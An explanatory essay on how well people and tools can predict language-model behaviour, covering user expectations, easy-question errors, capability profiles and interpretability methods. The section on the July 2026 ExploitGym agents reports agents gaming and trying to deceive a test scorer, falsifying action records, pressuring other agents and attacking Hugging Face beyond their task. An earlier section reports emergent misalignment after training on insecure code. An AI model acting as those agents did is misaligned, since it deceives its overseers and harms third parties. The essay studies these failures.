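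In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) surveyed how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

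Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT told them apart about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). That makes sense if people reason as they do about students, because a wrong answer to an easy question is much stronger evidence about harder questions than a right answer is.

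A model's success on one question was often a poor guide to how it would do on a related one. Participants who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of the players in one puzzle about a football team but lost track of them in an almost identical one.

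These misjudgements matter because people decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues write its performance in use as

performance = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h* is the share of questions of type *x* that people give to the model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary test fixes *h* in advance. In practice, *h* depends on what people think the model can do.

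Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who has seen the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If that user's questions are evenly divided among the subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model can answer everything the first can.

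Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their answers matched the confidence BERT predicted people would have in them. The score rises when people would trust right answers and doubt wrong ones. Wrong answers count more when the user needs to be surer before relying on the model. The table shows four of the eight.

| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
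| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and the worst when they carried a very large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because the scores under the very large penalty are very close together and rest on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. GPT-4 still led at the 90% level. Under the very large penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would trust the answers that turn out to be wrong. That figure was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca, so seeing one answer hardly helped people recognise either model's wrong answers. Real users see many more answers and may learn to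 do better.

### Errors on easy questions

People's sense of how hard a question is still helps somewhat in predicting whether a model will get it right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, the most recent of which were 2023 versions of GPT-4. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city near another one, answered science questions and rearranged information in texts. The researchers gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong.

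The models made more errors as difficulty rose, but they usually made some even at the lowest levels, except for GPT-4 on science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and not clearly on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe how this confuses users. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then answer correctly when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

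Older models often produced no usable answer, so users could tell they had failed. Newer ones nearly always answered, and many of the extra answers were plausible but wrong. They also didn't decline noticeably more often as questions got harder. In a second survey, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. The few safe areas were mainly easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort.

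Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused some of this by adding more difficult material to the training data and by penalising answers that sounded uncertain. All the models they tested are now out of date, and the study excluded reasoning models and models that use external tools.

Newer models make far fewer errors on easy questions, but they still make some. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined simple tests, removed faulty questions and checked every remaining error by hand. On one test, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, so faulty questions had caused most of the apparent failures. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned test. Researchers also put the everyday questions about trips to ten models in July 2026 and found errors that people seldom make.

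### Do the same errors come back?

Testing will reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, and users can plan around it, but a mistake it makes in a tenth of its attempts is easy to miss. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. The study also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which a ranking based on a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs in 83% of cases.

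Other errors are very stable. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models scored close to 100%, but on the hardest questions different families of models gave the same wrong answers. These errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities from several pieces of evidence and in areas where scientific knowledge is still changing. Overlapping training data may be the reason, though the study could not establish this. Asking a second model to check the first on such questions would give false reassurance.

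Many errors fall between these extremes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested instructions such as word limits, and counted a model as reliable only if it followed the instruction in all ten slightly different versions of a prompt. By this standard, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88%, and the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40%.

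If each version had the same independent risk of failure, the scores would have fallen much further, to about 66% for GPT-5 and 16% for Qwen, so the failures must cluster on certain prompts. A user who finds one failure has good reason to expect others on similar prompts.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the balance between stable and variable error in models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For each token that a model might write next, the study compares the probability that the model gives it, *p*(M), with the probability that a stronger model gives it, *p*(O). The disagreement is δ = log *p*(M) − log *p*(O), and its average square splits exactly into two parts:

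average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first part measures how much the model disagrees with the stronger one overall. The second is large when the stronger model gives high probability to some of the model's likely tokens and very low probability to others, so that the result depends heavily on which token the model picks. For example, if a model is evenly split between "Paris" and "Lyon" and the stronger model gives them 90% and 10%, the first part is about 0.26 and the second about 1.21.

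The variable part made up 31% of the total in the smallest model and 49% in the largest. It is also hard to detect because, according to Chakrabarti, the model's uncertainty about the next token affects only the first part. After a model makes something up, its uncertainty returns to normal within one token, but the variable part can stay high for up to 23 times as long. The model is then more likely to make something else up, even though it seems confident.

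This is a preprint by a single author. It covers models far smaller than commercial ones, and the trend may not continue in larger models. It also measures disagreement with a stronger model, which can itself be wrong.

Users can't reliably find out which questions a model will get wrong by asking it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models answered questions from a graduate economics exam and, in separate conversations, rated the difficulty of each question without solving it. Their ratings identified the very hardest questions but otherwise had little to do with how often the models succeeded.

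The same experiment added a misleading detail to some questions. This lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points on questions that a model normally got right at least half the time. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a model that always fails a question can't do any worse on it. Still, the largest drops came on questions that earlier testing would have marked as fairly safe for users to rely on.

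### Profiles of tasks and models

Better predictions are possible if difficulty is measured on several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes what a question demands on 18 scales, including quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science, everyday knowledge and understanding what other people think. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale by following written guidelines, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of these scales to pick small sets of questions for cheaper testing.

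A model has a matching profile of abilities. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A separate program called an assessor uses the demands of a new question to estimate whether the model will answer it correctly. Two questions that seem equally hard to a person can have quite different demand profiles, so a model could be very likely to solve one and unlikely to solve the other.

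The study reports that the assessor predicts well even on tasks and benchmarks it did not train on. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, puts the assessor's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. An assessor is most useful if it also identifies a good share of the failures.

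The method also depends on accurate ratings. The question about walking to the car wash looks easy on every scale unless the rater notices that the car has to be there. A language model that misses this when answering the question may also miss it when rating the question, and the assessor would then predict success. Developers have to measure a model's profile again whenever they change the model.

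### Bad code and bad character

Further training can change a model's behaviour in areas that seem to have nothing to do with the training data. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

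In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same flawed code, but training on these examples did not produce the effect, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. The effect seems to have depended on what the original examples implied about the assistant, since someone who secretly puts security holes in another person's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

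That explanation sounds almost obvious in hindsight, so it is important to know what people expected beforehand. Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

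The survey hid the real results in a list, which reduces hindsight bias. But rating how surprising a listed result is is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the survey may overstate how well researchers would have predicted it. The survey also reflects what researchers knew in early 2025. Other teams have since produced the same effect with different training data, including bad medical advice, and a specialist would now probably expect it.

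### What the July agents believed

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents (language models that carry out long tasks on a computer) on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' thinking from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

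Within hours, the agents had what one might guess they wanted, the answers to the test. They had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. They held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that another model would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

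About ten hours after the board opened, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time. The first agent described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how an agent had obtained its flag. The newcomer accepted this and organised hundreds of agents to find ways of deceiving the scorer. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced nine agents' assignments back to the newcomer.

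The belief also divided the agents into groups. Those that had already seen a worked-out flag were "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their records and disqualify them. Some agents warned new arrivals not to look at their own flags. Others pressured poisoned agents to join experiments that might ruin the poisoned agents' tasks, arguing that they had nothing left to lose. One agent wrote that its gut was against taking part, then decided that the value to the others justified the sacrifice.

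The mistake may have lasted because it was hard to test. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, so the other agents did not find out whether it had passed. Some agents left behind programs meant to report back from the scoring process, but METR describes only limited results, such as the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

This search for information led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. METR used a language model to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

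The French publication Contrepoints summarises an opinion piece by Cameron Berg, the founder of Reciprocal Research, who treats the episode as a case of false belief. He expects many readers to object that such systems cannot believe anything. Whether or not "belief" is the right word, what the agents had concluded about the scorer explains why they kept working after they had the answers, why they tried to falsify their records, and which of them were willing to take risks. People determined to pass an exam might act similarly if they thought the examiner would check their working.

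Other parts of their behaviour would have been hard to predict even with this knowledge. METR does not know why the agents tried to change the record of their actions but not their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read.

Their ethical limits were also uneven. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for permission. Another refused because it regarded this as social engineering, or manipulating people to get into a system. Yet when an attack on a company's servers began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. An observer who had seen only the exchange about the email might have concluded that they would not do this. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that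 did.

### No theory of generalisation

Pachocki (2026) uses the same refusal in *An Alien Mind* to illustrate how unevenly training carries over to new situations. OpenAI had taught its models values that should also have ruled out the attack, but the agents kept only to the limit on manipulating people.

He writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", meaning a theory of how a model's learning in training will carry over to new situations. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI makes testable predictions about its large training runs, but he describes them as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

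According to Pachocki, developers currently use two main methods to teach a model values, and both depend on generalisation. One rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well in typical cases but relies on training covering enough situations. The other shapes the model's character through the text it learns from, but later training on very hard goals can undo the effect. The model may then learn to adjust its good intentions to fit whatever achieves the goal.

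He says that without a theory, testing whether these methods have worked is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has tested this mainly by reading its models' written reasoning, which he says the company can rely on less and less.

Some prediction is possible without a theory. An assessor that uses profiles of demands and abilities can predict a model's result on a new question from its results on questions with similar demands. The assessor has much less evidence to use when conditions are unlike any in the model's tests. Pachocki expects more capable models to work in environments increasingly different from their training environments.

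## Does looking inside a system make it more predictable?

Understanding a model's internal computation might help predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, where behavioural predictors such as assessors are weakest. For example, someone who knows that a pocket calculator stores only eight digits can predict which multiplications it will get wrong without trying any.

Most evidence for particular mechanisms comes from interventions on the same prompts used to build the explanations. The swap from Texas to California showed that the Texas features matter when the question is about Dallas, but not that the same circuit operates when someone asks about a village or misspells the city's name.

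*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation should also predict what happens under new conditions. In one of its examples, researchers studying machine translation might conclude that part of a model tracks a person's gender, or that it tracks the person's profession as a proxy for gender. Repeated experiments may not rule out either explanation. But the two make different predictions about, say, a male nurse, and the right repair depends on which is correct.

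Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks passed a small test of this kind. As Li, Kaufmann and colleagues point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the team arrived at its "visual illusions" by inspecting attention patterns and proposing a specific way the model could fail.

### Detecting wrong answers

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In PriceTag, one of the five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that a model does this by comparing the price with each limit separately and answering yes if both comparisons succeed.

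In another task, IOI, the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The other three tasks cover facts, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and an instruction to act as if the model knew nothing about Harry Potter.

The researchers then altered the questions in ways that should not affect the answers, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model's accuracy dropped from 96% to 91% when they changed the currency, and from 98% to 71% when they reworded the IOI sentences. They wanted to detect which answers were wrong.

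Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate results it normally relies on, such as "the price is above the lower limit". The researchers first locate the activity that holds such a result. They copy it from the new question into several old questions that the model answers correctly, and count how often the answer comes out as the copied result implies. In its simplest form, the score for a new question *x* is

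score(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ match(*i*)

where *k* is the number of old questions, and match(*i*) is 1 if old question *i* gives the implied answer and 0 if not. A result that the model has computed in the usual way should still work in the old questions. If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows five of the ten altered settings. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

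| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

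On ordinary PriceTag questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with right answers only when prices were in dollars. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings.

Looking inside the model did not help on ordinary MMLU questions, where confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format, so the researchers knew very little about the mechanism. They also found activity in early layers that strongly controlled the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those early results correctly even when it goes wrong later.

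The method works only if someone has already worked out how the model does the task. It also uses the model's activity on the new question, so researchers can use it to detect that an answer is probably wrong, but not to predict in advance which questions will cause trouble.

### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

Li and colleagues attempted a forecast of that kind, using only a network's activity on familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of brackets. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a sequence of length *n*, a network could learn either of two rules:

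counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule gave a perfect score. The researchers tested the networks on sequences such as "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule. About a quarter of the networks accepted all of these sequences, as the counting rule requires, and about a tenth rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Eighteen networks judged them by the first symbol alone. None of the networks used that rule on sequences like those in training, where it would have misjudged half of the badly formed ones. The researchers suspect that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training, and that these networks had learned to override it only on data like their training data.

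Some networks had attention heads that picked out either the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones or all the other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar sequences. But 32% of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

The researchers also made predictions about networks they had left out of the analysis. The table uses the same measure as the previous one. The last column is for networks trained with a combination of depth and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) that was new to the predictor.

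| Prediction based on | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, the number of layers and the weight decay predicted a model's behavior better than its attention heads did. Evidence from the heads was useful only when the settings were new, and even then it was far from reliable.

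A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the grammatical rule. The published figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so knowing that a model had such a head helped fairly little in predicting whether it would follow the rule.

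Some heads predict the nesting rule even though they work against it. The researchers found this by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of head became worse at nesting, as expected if those heads helped carry out the rule. Networks with another type became better, so those heads had been working against it. Li and colleagues compare such signs to red hair, which geneticists have linked to painkiller tolerance even though the colour itself does not affect the painkiller.

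The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average. Someone who had tested the heads only on familiar data would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

This result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the activity a model uses is the best guide to its errors. But Huang and colleagues were judging single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues were comparing many networks. Researchers can use a by-product of training to tell which rule a network has learned if they have hundreds of similar networks to compare. Nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a leading commercial model, and Li and colleagues accept that their method may be hard to extend to large models.

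### A competition on olympiad problems

Štefánik and colleagues designed the AIMO Interpretability Challenge to test such predictions on much stronger models. Each entry receives an olympiad problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as renamed variables, and must predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly. One type of change removes a premise so that the problem has no solution. On one such problem, Qwen3.5's score fell from 100% to 10%.

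The organisers planned to use 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for the final test, with at least eight models. They have tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the three highest-ranked models in the latest olympiad. A probe on the model's activity was right 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures varied by 7.5 and 10 percentage points, respectively, across ten rounds of testing, so the probe may be hardly better than guessing.

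The rules allow entries to use token probabilities or any other statistics about a model's outputs, so the winner may not need to understand any mechanism. The more successful of the two trial methods didn't require such understanding. Comparing the best entry's performance with and without access to the model's internals would be more informative. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled entries to close on 25 October 2026 and a workshop for 11 December.

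### What circuit tracing leaves out

Entries to the competition run automatically, with an hour of computing time per problem. Circuit tracing, the source of much of what researchers know about Claude 3.5 Haiku, would be hard to fit into that format. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. But a reasoning model may write thousands of words about one olympiad problem.

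Even on the quarter of prompts where the method gave satisfying insight, Lindsey and colleagues say, the published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the rest is lost because the replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original's activity. The researchers make up the difference with what they call error nodes:

original activity = activity explained by features + error

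The error nodes keep the sums right, but nobody can interpret them. If an important step falls into the error, the graph will show that something influenced the answer but not what it was.

The researchers also group related features by hand and describe the short labels on individual features as very rough interpretations that miss a lot of detail.

Their interventions are also weaker evidence than they may seem. When the team changes a feature, it holds the activity at the changed values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the direct effects are guaranteed to match the graph, so a match there is not evidence that the graph is correct. In later layers, the graph may contain indirect routes that the original model lacks. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin".

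Each graph describes a single prompt, which is the most serious limit on using graphs for prediction. The attention patterns and error nodes differ for every prompt, so a graph for a question about Dallas may not apply to a question about another city. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it.

### Features or neurons?

People can't predict much from an explanation if its parts don't mean what their labels suggest. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to respond to all words beginning with a certain letter but skipped some of them. A feature for words starting with "s" might not respond to "short" because a separate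 feature for that word responds instead. Anyone relying on the label would wrongly expect the feature to respond to "short" and have no reason to suspect the mistake.

The list of features also depends on the second network's random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those weights. In one large example, only 30% of the features appeared in both lists. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a known failure mode of the method. Changing the method can also change what researchers find, as in Goodfire's comparison of features and neurons in GPT-2 Small.

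This is one reason for renewed interest in neurons, which are part of the model itself and so are the same for everyone who studies it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the MLPs are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, despite the usual objection that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Roughly, an explanation in terms of neurons needs no more parts than one in terms of features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata made the more general claim that individual neurons are interpretable.

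A short list of neurons is only useful for prediction if somebody can say what each one does. Choi and colleagues automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in a small Llama model and found them similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures. But in an earlier study, from 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

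A compromise is to start from the neurons and split the confusing ones. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. A neuron's weights can be converted into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers noticed that neurons with one clear meaning have scores with high kurtosis,

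kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

which is large when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close together. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that raised 1% of the words by the same amount and left the others alone would have a kurtosis of about 98. The method looks for directions within a neuron's weights that score highly on this measure. Because it needs no text, its results can't depend on a particular choice of text, although a neuron may still respond to something that no small group of words describes.

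The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides made predictions. Researchers could explain the same behaviour once with features and once with neurons, use each explanation to write down predictions for a set of new prompts, and then run the model. Counting an explanation's parts or asking whether its labels sound sensible can't show which explanation better predicts the model's behaviour.

### Concepts without words

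Both sides describe what they find in ordinary words. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, that these words will not be enough. If people and machines divide up the world differently, as they assume, some of a model's concepts will have no human name, and the nearest existing word will be misleading. They propose inventing new words that are general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

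Researchers can add a new word to a language model by giving it an extra token and adjusting only the list of numbers that represents that token, using examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. Hewitt and colleagues made one such word for answer length and another for variety among answers, and could use the words in prompts to control both.

In a follow-up, the team asked models to explain new words in plain English, then replaced each word in a prompt with its explanation. If the model behaves the same way, the explanation has captured at least part of the word's meaning. Some successful explanations used words that seemed to people unrelated to the behaviour. A person reading such an explanation would predict the wrong behaviour, even though the explanation works on the model.

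Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so these experiments show that new words can control a model, but not that models have important concepts people lack. The chess ideas grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are better evidence of such concepts, though they mostly combined familiar elements in unusual ways. Still, if unnamed concepts are common, some features that seem vague may be precise but mislabeled.

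### From single answers to general conduct

When a task is narrow and researchers know how a model normally does it, evidence from inside the model is now a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. This evidence can also help show which of two known rules a small network has learned. In both cases, the researchers knew what to look for before they began.

Predicting how an agent will behave on a job it has never been given is much harder. Counterfactual simulation works for PriceTag because the two comparisons that lead to the right answer are easy to write down, but nobody can write down a similar procedure for staying within the spirit of one's instructions. METR explained the July attack on Hugging Face after it happened, using the agents' messages and written reasoning. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods of studying mechanisms are suitable or sufficient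 for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

A more modest use of explanations is to help choose what to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes looking inside a model for signs of likely weaknesses and building difficult test questions around them. Researchers developed the visual illusions for Claude 3.5 Haiku in much this way. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, because running the model on the new questions will show whether the suspected weakness is real. Li and colleagues hope such work will eventually give models something like the engineering tolerances that users rely on to judge in advance where an instrument may fail.
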